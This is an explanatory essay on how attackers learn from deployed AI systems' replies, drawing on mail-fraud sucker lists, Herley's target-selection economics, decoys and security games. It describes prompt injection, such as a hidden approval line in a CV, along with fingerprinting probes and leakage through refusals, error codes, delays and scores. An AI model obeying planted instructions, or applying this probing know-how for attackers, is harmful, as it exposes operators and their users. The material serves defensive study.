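# How attackers learn from the replies of deployed AI systems, and the economics of returning to the same targets

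## How a reply tells an attacker whom to target

Fraudsters keep "sucker lists" of people who have already responded to a fraud, both to reuse and to sell to one another. According to the FTC's *Refund and Recovery Scams*, a warning from the US consumer protection agency, they do this because they think people who fell for one scheme will probably fall for another. People who attack AI systems over the internet may keep similar records of which systems are running, which model each one uses, and which ones follow a stranger's instructions. The operator of an AI system has some influence over those records because the operator decides what a stranger gets back.

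Patrice Runner's postal fraud shows how replies identify targets when the victims are people. From 1994 to 2014, Runner sent Americans letters in the names of two well-known psychics, promising wealth and happiness for a fee. Anyone who paid once then received dozens more letters, and some people paid dozens of times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Sentenced for Operating $175M Psychic Mass-Mailing Fraud Scheme*. Runner's group also rented and traded mailing lists with other mail frauds. The Justice Department reports that Daniel Arnold, a list broker and co-conspirator, admitted renting other mailers the names of people who had responded to deceptive mailings, so that those mailers could send more.

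In late December 2025, two internet addresses began sending short, harmless messages, such as "hi" and "How many states are there in the United States?", to decoy AI servers belonging to the security company GreyNoise. The senders tried more than 70 model endpoints (addresses where a program can send requests to a model). GreyNoise thinks they wanted to find out which model was answering without setting off an alarm, and concludes that they were building target lists. The senders presumably recorded any endpoint that answered as live, but GreyNoise's logs don't show what they did with the answers.

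### Systems, agents and probes

A deployed system is an AI model or agent in real use, together with its filters, tools and interface. These other parts matter because an outsider interacts with the whole system. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter that blocked the message before it reached the model, and the sender can sometimes tell which.

An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, sending messages or paying, as well as answering. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to act with.

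A probe, such as the question about the number of states, is a low-effort message that someone sends to see how a target responds, before a full attack or instead of one.

Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an AI system reads, hoping the system will obey it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. Language models have no firm boundary between instructions and text they should only read, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

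The candidate still sees the outcome, which may be an invitation, a rejection, an acknowledgement that arrives after four seconds, or no reply. Any of these can reveal something about the employer's system, whether or not the employer meant to disclose it. Response leakage is information about a system's identity, defences or weaknesses that its observable behaviour reveals.

The closest standard term is "observable discrepancy", from MITRE's *CWE-203*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. Under this definition, a product has the weakness when it behaves differently in different circumstances, an unauthorized outsider can observe the difference, and the difference exposes something relevant to security, such as whether an operation succeeded. A reply is therefore informative only to the extent that the system would have replied differently if the facts were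 different.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 out of 10,000 systems would obey a certain planted instruction. Half of those 100 answer a probe with a particular error message, as do 5 percent of the other 9,900. An attacker who probes all 10,000 gets the message from 50 systems that would obey and 495 that would not. About one in eleven of the systems that sent the message would therefore obey, compared with one in a hundred overall. The odds improved because systems that would obey were ten times as likely to send the message. If both groups sent it equally often, it would not help the attacker tell them apart, however long it was.

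### Existence, identity and yielding

A reply can reveal that a target exists, what the target is, and whether it yields, meaning that it does what the attacker wants.

Almost any reply, even an error, shows that a system exists. It takes more work to identify which model or software is answering from how it answers. This is called fingerprinting, and it is useful when the attacker already knows that model's weak points. Attackers ultimately care about whether the system will yield to an attack, which usually takes the most resources to test because the test may have to be a real attack.

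In CBS News' *The Suckers List*, M. Hasan Aijaz, an FTC attorney, describes how fraudsters rank their targets in a pyramid. Someone who calls back, or presses one during a recorded message, confirms that the phone number works and moves up a step. Giving a name moves the person up again, and giving an account number and bank information brings them near the top. A person who responds becomes more valuable to the next caller even if they don't pay.

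MITRE's *CWE-205* makes a similar distinction between identity and yielding for software. A product's behaviour can expose how it differs from others that do the same job, or it can expose the product's "internal state or decision process".

How much a reply reveals depends on what the attacker wants. GreyNoise believes its visitors were looking for misconfigured servers that pass strangers' requests on to paid commercial models. An attacker who wants free use of an expensive model learns most of what they need from a correct answer about the number of states, because the server has just answered a stranger's request without charge. An attacker who wants an agent to forward its owner's private email learns little from the same answer except that a model is there.

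### Choosing targets and improving the attack

Attackers can use this knowledge for selection, which means finding the targets that a fixed message works on, or for refinement, which means changing the message until it works on one target. For selection, a dishonest candidate could send the same doctored CV to two hundred employers and note which of them offered an interview. For refinement, the candidate could keep applying to one employer, rewriting the hidden line after each rejection until an invitation came.

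Attackers use sucker lists mostly to choose whom to target. MITRE's advice on error messages in CWE-203 is instead about how attackers can use detailed messages to improve their original attack.

Choosing targets and refining an attack require different amounts of information and leave different traces. An attacker can choose targets using a single yes or no from each of many systems. Refining an attack takes a long series of replies from one target, or from a good copy of it, though the series can be shorter if each reply reveals more. An operator can therefore watch for refinement, but may see only one odd message from an attacker who is choosing targets.

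### What an outsider can observe

The written answer is only one of the channels through which a system gives information away.

- Wording. Phrasing, formatting habits and statements a model makes about itself can point to the family of models it belongs to.
- Refusal. A refusal shows that something examined the message and objected. If it also names the rule, the sender knows what to change.
- Error code. Servers return a short number or label when they do not complete a request. Separate codes for a blocked message, a malformed one and one message too many let the sender distinguish cases that would otherwise look alike.
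- Score. Some systems return a number, such as how well a CV matches a job. Scores are especially useful for refinement because they can creep upwards with each small improvement, while a plain yes or no stays the same until the attack works.
- Delay. A filter that stops a message before it reaches the model may answer sooner than the model would have.
- A visible action. An agent opens a link, sends an email or makes a payment, and someone outside sees it happen.
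- No reply. The address may be dead, or a filter may have discarded the message. Which is likelier depends on how the same address has treated other messages.

Agents also reveal information through their visible actions, even when they answer no questions. This channel is easy to forget because nobody writes anything to the attacker. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) assumes an attacker who runs a website that an agent visits, and who sees only which pages the agent requests, how many, in what order and when. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the observer is a defender, the owner of a target machine, who tries to infer which model and surrounding software drive an attacking agent using only the traces its actions leave.

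### Silence, uniform replies and misleading replies

Operators can control these channels in three ways. The first is silence, which means sending no reply. The second is a uniform reply, which means giving the same observable reply whatever the reason for a block or failure. MITRE's example is a login page that displays "incorrect username or password" without revealing which was wrong. The third is a misleading reply, which the operator designs to make the attacker draw a false conclusion.

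It is hard to make a system's responses look the same to an attacker, who can observe more than the text of a reply. If an agent ignores an email but opens the link inside it, the sender's website records the visit even though no reply arrives. A sender can also tell identically worded refusals apart if they arrive after different delays. If a system answers ordinary messages and drops suspicious ones, a patient sender can try both kinds and infer that silence means refusal.

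All this makes the system harder for honest users to use. MITRE acknowledges that an error message can be so cryptic that it confuses the people it is meant to help. When a system silently drops a customer's legitimate request, the customer can't tell whether to rephrase it, wait or complain.

Misleading replies are the most ambitious of the three. GreyNoise's servers were honeypots, decoys that record what attackers do to them, so if the scanners did compile a list of targets, it may well contain machines with nothing to steal. But attackers can test for decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that visitors to another set of decoys posed a riddle whose numbers changed every time, which would expose a server that sent canned answers.

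### Where a model is unlike a person

Criminologists call what happens to people on sucker lists repeat victimization, meaning that the same person or system is successfully attacked more than once. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) describes mail frauds in which this happened regularly and whose operators kept customer-style databases. *Preventing repeat and near repeat crime concentrations* (Farrell and Pease, 2017) gives two explanations for repeat victimization, called flag and boost. In the flag account, the target has a lasting trait that would attract any offender who noticed it. In the boost account, the first crime makes the next more likely. For example, a burglar who has been inside a house knows the layout and the way out.

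Both ideas apply fairly well to software. An unprotected server is a flag, and a planted instruction that worked yesterday is a boost because it gives its author a reason to come back. But a deployed model differs from a person in at least four ways, some of which help the attacker and others the defender.

Many deployments use the same model. If an attack exploits a quirk of that model, it may work on every business that uses it, and then the record worth keeping is the text of the attack rather than the address where it worked. The closest human analogue is Farrell and Pease's extension of the "near repeat" to thefts of the same make of phone or car, which count as related crimes because the products are alike. But deployments of the same model are seldom identical. Two companies may use different filters and give the model different tools, so a success at one is good evidence, but not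 proof, that the attack will work at the other.

People and models also differ in what they remember. Many deployed models start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so attackers can easily refine an attack over repeated attempts that might make a person wary. But people's memories also give fraudsters a reason to return, because someone who remembers losing money wants it back. Military Consumer, a US government advice site, warns of scammers who buy lists of past victims and then pose as helpers who can recover the loss. Attackers don't have this reason to return to a model that doesn't remember the attack.

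An operator can also patch a system overnight. Changing the model, tightening a filter or removing a tool can make an entry on an attacker's list out of date, which can't be done with a list of retired people to defraud by telephone. How much protection this gives is unclear. In its notice, NIST asks respondents what methods and risks are involved in patching agents. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If that is right, a patch makes the exact text an attacker has refined less useful, but has less effect on the value of knowing that a certain company lets a model read strangers' documents and act on them.

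The operator can see all of a system's traffic at once, whereas someone who receives a psychic's letter sees only that letter. GreyNoise could pick out a scanning campaign because two addresses had sent all of it. Stateful detection, which means spotting an attack from a series of queries rather than any single one, depends on seeing that traffic together, and it can stand in for the memory that the model lacks. David C expects attackers to have to refine their attacks, and so advises operators to log inputs and outputs and to respond to failed tool calls, which may be early attempts. The operator's advantage shrinks when an attacker spreads the work over many accounts, or when each company runs its own copy of a freely downloadable model and no single operator sees the whole pattern.

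### What the evidence has to settle

To learn whether a reply changes what attackers do next, we need to know whether they return more often to AI systems that answered, and whether they would have stayed away or done less damage if the operator had sent no reply or sent everyone the same reply.

Logs of repeat visits are not enough to show whether a server's replies bring attackers back. A server that answers strangers is often badly configured in other ways too, and attackers might return for those reasons whatever it replied. That would be a flag, and changing the replies would achieve little. To isolate the effect of the reply, someone would have to take otherwise similar systems, let a random half answer, and compare how many attackers return to each half.

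## The economics of choosing targets

When failed attacks cost something, an attacker wants to know in advance which targets are worth the effort, so a record of who replied is valuable. If attacks cost nothing, the attacker could attack everyone and would have no use for that record. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, modeled this choice in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). He noticed that attackers have the same trouble with false alarms as the people who try to detect attacks.

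### Herley's model

In a population of N people or systems, some are viable targets, which means that attacking them yields a profit. Victim density, d, is the viable share of the population. The attacker makes a net gain of G from attacking a viable target and loses C from attacking any other target. C covers the emails, phone calls and hours that go into an attack before the target drops out.

A rich target is not necessarily a viable one. Herley points out that everyone knows who the world's richest people are, but attacking them is not a sure path to wealth. An attacker who steals a banking password but can't move the money irreversibly has also failed. Similarly, an AI agent that obeys a planted instruction but has no access to anything worth stealing would not be a viable target.

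An attacker who goes after everyone makes d × G − (1 − d) × C per target on average. This is a profit only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1 percent of the population is viable, for example, an attack is profitable only if the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. If failures are free, an attack is profitable as long as there are any viable targets, and Herley thinks spam comes close to this.

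Most attackers know something about their targets, such as where they live or what software they run. Herley supposes that the attacker boils this down to a single score for each target and attacks everyone who scores above some threshold. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable targets that the attacker goes after, and the false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable targets that the attacker goes after by mistake. The expected return from the whole campaign is then

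(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

Attacking everyone is the case where both rates equal 1.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates, since the attacker attacks more viable targets and more non-viable ones. A graph of tp against fp for every threshold is called a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the attacker attacks nobody, to the top right, where they attack everybody. A useless score gives a straight diagonal line, while a good one gives a curve that climbs steeply at first, when the attacker is choosing the most obvious targets, and then flattens out. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen viable target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-viable one. In Herley's main example, it is 0.9.

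The attacker makes the most money by stopping at the point where the slope of the curve equals

(1 − d)/d × C/G

Up to that point, the profit from additional viable targets covers the losses on additional unprofitable ones. Beyond it, the attacker leaves the remaining viable targets alone, even though attacking each one would be profitable, because finding them would cost more than they would earn.

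Herley gives an example in which a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs, and compares a population where 10% of targets are viable with one where 1% are.

| | d = 1/10 | d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the best point | 1 | 11 |
| Share of viable targets attacked (tp) | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Share of other targets attacked (fp) | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Share of population attacked at all | 24.6% | 1.63% |
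| Share of population successfully attacked | 8.18% | 0.34% |

The second population has a tenth as many viable targets but about 1/24 as many victims. On these figures, profit per member of the population falls even faster, from about 57 percent of the cost of a failed attack to under 2 percent. The exact numbers depend on the curve, but the number of victims always falls faster than the density of viable targets.

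At a density of one in ten, attacking everyone would break even, so all of the attacker's profit in that column comes from telling targets apart. A revealing reply helps the attacker do this better.

### Rare victims and small budgets

An attacker who looks for rare victims needs a score that ranks potential targets very accurately. Herley guesses that developing one that ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 99 percent of the time might take hundreds of known victims. But when only one person in 100,000 is viable, an attacker with a mediocre score can profitably find only a handful of victims in a population of 200 million. Herley calls this a Catch-22, because building a score good enough to find victims requires already having found many.

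Attackers also need enough money to last until their first success. Suppose a failed attack costs $20, a success earns 1,000 times that, and the attacker operates at the most profitable point on the curve. The attacker still has a 37 percent chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000 attempts and losing $20,000. Someone who starts with $10,000 has a roughly 60 percent chance of running out of money before the first victim. They also can't tell whether they are unlucky or have misjudged the opportunity. Herley concludes that attackers with limited budgets will go after only the best prospects. If one in 10,000 targets is viable and the attacker needs a success every 20 attempts, they have to operate where the slope is 500 instead of 10.

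An attacker who misjudges the opportunity can earn far less than expected. Herley imagines one who overestimates density by a factor of ten and the ratio of gain to cost by a factor of five, and who thinks their score is right 99 percent of the time when it is right only 90 percent. This attacker's return is nearly 7,000 times smaller than expected.

Someone would pay for a sucker list because the density of viable targets on it is already high, and because it supplies the examples that a newcomer lacks. Herley assumed that attackers would not share this kind of data, since competitors only reduce each other's returns. But some mail fraudsters rented names to one another, so the Catch-22 is probably weaker than his model implies.

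It may be even weaker for attackers of AI systems, who can often rent or download the model a target uses and practise on it in private. This helps them develop an attack, but they can't learn from it which businesses have connected that model to something valuable.

### Why an absurd letter can pay

Herley used the model to explain why so many advance-fee fraudsters, who promise a stranger a fortune and then ask for payments to release it, say the money comes from Nigeria. On a website that catalogues their emails, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 percent mentioned some other West African country. By 2012 this story was so widely mocked that anyone who wanted as many replies as possible would surely have picked another country.

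But the senders don't necessarily want as many replies as possible. Sending the email costs almost nothing, whereas each reply starts a long correspondence that someone has to conduct by hand. People who correspond for a few weeks and then back out waste the fraudster's time, and an absurd letter keeps most of them from replying. A more plausible letter would attract more replies and more victims, but Herley argues that it would earn less overall.

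In Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, the anthropologist Radu Umbres points out that Herley had no data on how often any of these letters succeeded. His rival explanation is that the first successful fraudsters were Nigerian, and their friends and relatives copied them. Claiming to be somewhere else takes documents, bank accounts and trustworthy accomplices there, which newcomers can't afford. Perhaps most of the Nigerian letters come from beginners who rarely succeed, while a few better-funded fraudsters make more money with other stories.

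In a blog post that reuses Herley's title, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Davi Ottenheimer disputes the idea that victims are the most gullible people. He and the anthropologist Harriet Ottenheimer collected these scam emails for seven years. They report that the victims were mainly well-educated professionals, such as doctors and bankers, whose past success made them confident about taking risks.

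Ottenheimer's objection challenges Herley's description of the victims more than his model. The letter works as a filter if the people who answer it are unusually likely to pay, whether they are gullible or overconfident. Umbres's objection is more serious, because the arithmetic shows only that an absurd letter could be the most profitable one, not that it is, let alone that anyone chose it for this reason. Both explanations can also be true, since people who copy letters that worked for someone they know may end up with a good filter without thinking about false positives. To test whether absurd letters are the most profitable, someone would have to compare what different letters earn per hour of work. Until then, it seems best to treat Herley's account of the Nigerian letter as plausible but unproven, and to rely on the model only for the narrower claim that sorting targets is valuable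 when failures are costly.

### What a probe is worth

The opening letter is a kind of probe, because it costs little to send and the sender uses the answer to decide who gets the expensive treatment. The same formula can be used to calculate the value of an AI system's answer to a probe. The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration and don't come from Herley or a real attack.

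Suppose one system in a thousand is viable, a successful attack earns $1,000 and a failed one costs $20. An attacker who attacks every system earns, on average, $1 per target from the viable systems and loses $19.98 on the others. That is a net loss of about $19 per target, so a sensible attacker would stay away.

Now suppose the attacker can first send each system a probe that costs a tenth of a cent. 80 percent of viable systems and 1 percent of the others give a certain reply, and the attacker goes after only those systems. For each system probed, successes bring in 80 cents on average and failures cost 20 cents, so after paying for the probe, the loss of $19 becomes a profit of about 60 cents. Only 7 percent of the systems that give the reply are viable, but with these costs the attacker makes a profit if more than 2 percent are.

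The attacker gains the 60 cents only because systems reply differently to the probe. If they all gave the same reply, the probe would not distinguish between targets, and the attacker would again either lose $19 a target or stay away.

Replies don't have to be uniform to have this effect. The telltale reply was 80 times as likely to come from a viable system as from a non-viable one. The attack stops being profitable once that ratio falls to about 20, which is also the slope that Herley's formula gives for these numbers. An error message that is only ten times as likely to come from a viable system is too weak a clue to make the attack profitable by itself. But if the delay before the reply is an independent clue of the same strength, the two together are 100 times as likely to come from a viable system, so an operator who fixes the wording but not the timing may gain little.

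Suppose a failed attack costs 50 cents instead of $20, and nothing else changes. Attacking everyone now earns about 50 cents a target, and probing first earns about 79 cents. A uniform reply still lowers the attacker's profit, but it no longer stops the attack.

| Cost of a failed attack | Profit per target, attacking everyone | Profit per target, probing first | Effect of uniform replies |
|---|---|---|---|
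| $100 | −$98.90 | −$0.20 | None, since no attack pays |
| $20 | −$18.98 | $0.60 | The attack stops |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.79 | Profit falls, and the attacker goes after everyone |
| $0.10 | $0.90 | $0.80 | None, since the attacker doesn't bother to probe |

When a failed attack costs the attacker 50 cents, uniform replies cut the attacker's profit by more than a third but raise the number of successful attacks by a quarter. The attacker goes after 80 percent of the viable systems and 1 percent of the rest when replies are informative, but goes after all of them when replies are uniform, including the fifth of viable systems that the probe would have missed. In this example, uniform replies prevent attacks only when a failure costs between about $1 and $80.

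Real attackers may not calculate like this. In *Assessing the Influence of Different Types of Probing on Adversarial Decision-Making*, Sayed, Khan and colleagues (2023) simulated attackers who learn by remembering their past choices. In each round the attacker faced four servers, two of them decoys, and could probe up to five times before attacking or retreating. Raising the price of probing decoys had little effect. The share of choices not to probe was 16 percent when probing was free and 20 percent when the price rose with each decoy probed. Earlier data from human players showed a similarly small change.

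This is weak evidence that attackers ignore costs. When the penalty was constant, players lost five points for probing a decoy but gained five for probing a real server, so random probing neither gained nor lost points on average. The simulated attackers kept probing even though the system's answers told them nothing, since it lied at random about which servers were real in half of the rounds. If real attackers behave similarly, uniform replies might make probes useless without making them less frequent.

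### When failures become cheap

Much of the cost of a failed fraud is the labour of talking to people. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that language models would take over this work, so fraudsters would no longer need the absurd letter. A fraudster who can hold thousands of conversations at once can include doubtful people. In Herley's terms, a lower C makes the best slope shallower, so the attacker moves right along the curve and accepts more failures to reach more victims.

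Costs seem to have fallen a long way. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), Squire ran simulated scam conversations for about 2.5 cents per payment. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that one complete automated run of its prototype extortion software costs about 70 cents. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. In its experiment, 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in fully automated emails, the same as for emails by human experts, which suggests that most of the gain comes from saved labour rather than better emails.

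Checking what a target is worth has become cheaper too. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had language models search half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron for passwords, card numbers and similar secrets. At 2025 prices this cost $60 to $100, or roughly 40 to 67 cents per employee. An older automatic tool cost $1.50 in total, but found about half as many passwords and made more mistakes. Carlini and colleagues thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expected that to change as models got cheaper.

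These are all attacks on people or their computers. An attack on an AI system may be cheaper still, since the attacker may only have to send some text. Many such attacks would then fall in the bottom rows of the table above, where uniform replies have little effect. But some costs don't fall when models get cheaper. Herley observes that few programs output cash, and that emptying a stolen bank account requires recruiting and managing money mules, who let criminals pass funds through their accounts. The choice of targets therefore depends on when the attacker finds out that an attack has failed. If an agent ignores a planted instruction, the attacker has wasted a message, but if the agent obeys and the stolen payment then bounces, the attacker may have lost a mule.

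### One weakness or twenty

Herley also considers what happens when the same number of viable targets are split among several weaknesses, each needing its own attack. In the example with a density of one in a hundred, the attacker goes after 34 percent of viable targets when they all share a weakness. If half have one weakness and half another, each attack faces half the density, and the share falls to 21.3 percent. With twenty weaknesses it falls to 1.96 percent, about one-seventeenth as many victims, although no target has become harder to attack. In Herley's extreme case, there are 10,000 weaknesses, each affecting one person in 10,000. Everyone is vulnerable to something, but the most profitable strategy reaches fewer than 1 percent of people.

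Deployed AI systems tend to have the opposite arrangement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. If twenty products with separate weaknesses all switched to the same model and came to share one weakness, Herley's calculation would apply in reverse, and the number of victims could rise 17-fold.

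Using models from different providers adds less diversity than the number of providers suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such models pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, though this doesn't necessarily mean they share security weaknesses.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure shared weaknesses directly. They look for the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a given share of a group of models, and divide that number by the size of the group. In a group of ten models, the score at 80 percent coverage is 0.2 if two attacks are enough to compromise eight of them, and 0.8 if each of the eight needs its own attack.

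The first test used 20 varied small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Each was trained further on labels from the same "teacher" model, a process called distillation. Afterwards it took noticeably fewer distinct attacks to compromise 85 percent of the group. The programs were about as easy to attack individually as before, so testing each one separately would have missed the change. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a version of Claude Opus also had lower estimated scores than the groups they started from. The method assumes an attacker who can inspect the models' inner workings, so the shared attacks would probably be harder to find for an outsider who sees only replies.

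Fingerprinting could undo the protection that diversity gives. Suppose there are twenty kinds of system in equal numbers, and 1 percent of each kind is viable, but only to an attack made for that kind. If an attacker can't tell the kinds apart, only one system in 2,000 is a viable target for each attack. An attacker who can identify each system from a reply that is easy to get can send it only the attack that fits, which brings the density back to one in 100. This is a reason for operators to hide which model they use, even if the name seems harmless.

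The other is a lower cost of failure. The best slope depends on density and on C/G, so splitting one weakness into twenty has almost the same effect as making each failed attack twenty times as expensive. If the cost of a failed attack then falls from $20 to $1, the drop almost cancels the effect of the split.

Herley's model leaves out the cost of finding a weakness. Carlini and colleagues include it in a simpler formula, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left small programs alone. Language models can already find simple flaws in obscure software, and Carlini and colleagues expect this to make small programs worth attacking, in which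 case rare systems would lose some of the safety they get from being rare.

### Decoys

Defenders can also lower victim density by adding targets that look viable but aren't. Herley suggests this as a relatively unexplored defence, and his model implies it could be powerful when victims are already rare. On one of his curves, cutting density from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the number of victims 45-fold, and cutting density from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces the number 3,500-fold.

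The made-up probe example shows how many decoys this might take. Among 10,000 systems there are ten viable ones, and the attacker who probes first makes about $6,000. Each decoy that gives the telltale reply costs the attacker another $20 for a failed attack, so about 300 decoys, or 30 for every viable system, would wipe out the profit. If a failed attack costs only 50 cents, it takes almost 16,000 decoys, more than the number of real systems. Cheap failures therefore weaken decoys as well as uniform replies, unless the decoys somehow make failure expensive again.

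Defenders can make fraud less profitable by keeping scammers talking to AI decoys. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, model a conversation between a scammer and someone who may be a real victim or an AI decoy. After each message, the scammer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the other party is real, then decides whether to continue, test them or give up. The scammer gains 100 points if a victim pays, loses 5 for each turn spent on a decoy and loses 20 for giving up. If the scammer names a bank account to a decoy, the defender can report it and the scammer loses the account.

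The scammer's average profit turned negative when decoys made up between 55 and 60 percent of contacts. That share is probably so high because everyone else in the model is a genuine victim, and about half of them pay. Herley's fraudsters have to find one victim among thousands of people who will never pay, so their profits are much thinner and fewer decoys would wipe them out. Satyam and colleagues say that their thresholds describe the model and are not forecasts.

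The scammer also became more suspicious as decoys became more common, abandoning under 1 percent of conversations when decoys made up 5 percent of contacts and 78 percent when they made up 80 percent. The decoys collected the most bank accounts at a share of about 45 percent, below the level at which scamming stopped being profitable. A defender who wants information would therefore deploy fewer decoys than one who wants to put scammers out of business.

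Cutting the scammer's cost per message to an eighth raised their average profit from about 29 points to 40. But the scammer also stopped giving up on doubtful conversations, and decoys obtained account details in 32 percent of their conversations, up from 22 percent. Cheaper messages also don't remove the cost of bank accounts. In every simulated campaign, the scammer ran out of accounts before the defender ran out of email identities, though this is partly because the scammer started with 50 accounts and the defender with 1,000 identities.

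Satyam and colleagues also conclude that decoys come out ahead if they get better at imitating victims as fast as scammers get better at spotting decoys. The runs they cite give this only limited support. Both abilities are scored from 0 to 1. They also simulated evenly matched levels, but in the runs they label as equal progress, the decoys' skill is always higher once the race begins, for example 0.5 against 0.25 and 0.75 against 0.5.

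### Attackers who learn over time

The attacker in Herley's model picks a threshold once. Later work in game theory studies attackers who observe, learn and return. This work often uses "security games", in which a defender decides how to protect several targets and an attacker responds.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows how much a single observation can help an attacker. In one example, a defender randomly assigns two guards to four targets. If the attacker knows only the odds, the defender can break even on average. If the attacker can also see whether target 1 has a guard, the result depends on how the defender pairs the targets. When the defender always guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, the attacker can work out where both guards are, and the defender loses 1.33 points on average. Varying the pairs more reduces the loss to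 0.89. The best plan, which always guards target 1 and varies only the other guard, reduces it to 0.33.

That plan works because the attacker sees the same thing every time they look, which makes it the physical equivalent of a uniform reply. But the defender still does worse than if nothing had leaked, because one guard now has to stay at target 1.

A secret becomes harder to keep the more often it is used. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their games, one player knows something the other doesn't but can profit from it only by acting on it, and those actions gradually reveal it. As *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) explains, if the secret is the player's only advantage, the total gain from it grows no faster than roughly the square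 root of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the average advantage per round is then at most about a tenth of what it could be over 100 rounds. An operator who blocks messages according to a secret rule has a similar problem, because the sender learns something about the rule from every block. But the operator can change the rule, while the secret in these games stays fixed.

*Moving Target Defense for Service-oriented Mission-critical Networks* (2023) describes a model called PLADD, short for probabilistic learning attacker and dynamic defender, in which changing the system is central. An attacker who succeeds may learn about the system and so need less time for the next attack. This is the boost account of repeat victimization in mathematical form. The defender has a limited budget for countermeasures and must decide when to use them.

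An attacker can also apply lessons from one target to others like it. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) reviews SHARP, a model in which poachers judge a location by their past successes and failures at similar locations. Criminals who used AI systems' replies this way would keep a list of promising types of system as well as the addresses of individual systems.

Some of this work concerns what the defender should reveal. In the Cyber Deception Game, which *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) surveys, the defender moves first and chooses how each machine will answer an attacker's scans, so that valuable machines can pass for worthless ones. According to *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), finding the best set of answers is computationally hard in general, but approximate methods exist. The same survey describes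 an argument by Horák and colleagues against ejecting intruders as soon as they are detected. An ejected intruder can start again undetected, having learned something about what gives them away. It may be better to let them stay for a while and feed them useless data. An instant refusal from an AI system could have the same drawback, but letting the attack continue is risky if the system is an agent that can spend real money.

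Defenders learn too, and attackers can exploit that. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) consider a defender who works out what an attacker wants by watching the attacker's responses. If the attacker responds untruthfully, the defender usually ends up with the cautious strategy they could have calculated without watching anyone. Attackers might similarly use deceptive probes to mislead an operator who adjusts filters to match the probes in their logs. Gan and colleagues found that defenders did significantly better if they allowed for such manipulation and committed in advance to how they would use what they learned.

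## What fraudsters' own records show about repeat victims

In Herley's model, an attacker would like to know in advance which targets will pay. Mail fraudsters spent two decades collecting this information, and the US Postal Inspection Service seized some of their files. A team led by the research institute RTI International analysed four of the seized databases under a federal grant. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023), the grant report, explains that the fraudsters' software recorded who sent each payment, when, and for how much.

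Two of the frauds sold psychic readings in the names of Maria Duval and Maria Rochefort. The other two, Fennel-Kern and Data Matrix Inc. (DMI), told people that they had won a sweepstake or lottery and had to pay a fee to collect the prize. The Maria Duval fraud was the largest and took about $185 million from 918,126 Americans.

### Matching payments to people

The databases listed payments, so the researchers had to work out which ones came from the same person. This was laborious because the entries were full of misspellings and sometimes had first and last names reversed. The Postal Inspection Service added an 11-digit ZIP code to most addresses, which identifies a single delivery point. The researchers dropped foreign payments and entries of zero dollars, then matched the remaining records with Dedupe.io, a program that learns from examples. For each database, they labelled at least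 100 pairs of records as belonging to the same person and at least 100 as belonging to different people, and the program sorted the rest. They then repeated the matching across all four databases.

The researchers checked samples of the program's output by hand. About 0.4 percent of the individuals it identified were mixtures of different people, and it missed at least 2.9 percent of the links it should have made. A missed link makes one repeat victim look like two separate victims, so the study probably understates repetition slightly. The researchers also left out 2.8 million DMI payments, worth $49.3 million, because they couldn't connect them to a name. On the other hand, they accepted matches between people with the same surname and address, so some of those counted as one victim are really couples.

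The combined data cover 1,383,755 victims and 11,870,085 payments between 1999 and 2018.

### A few people paid most of the money

Nearly 62 percent of victims paid more than once. The average victim paid about nine times and lost $251 in total, but the averages hide enormous differences. (The middle row of this table is calculated from the other two and the totals.)

| Number of payments | Share of victims | Average total loss | Share of revenue |
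|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | $22 | 3% |
| 2 to 20 | 53% | about $160 | 35% |
| More than 20 | 9% | $1,771 | 62% |

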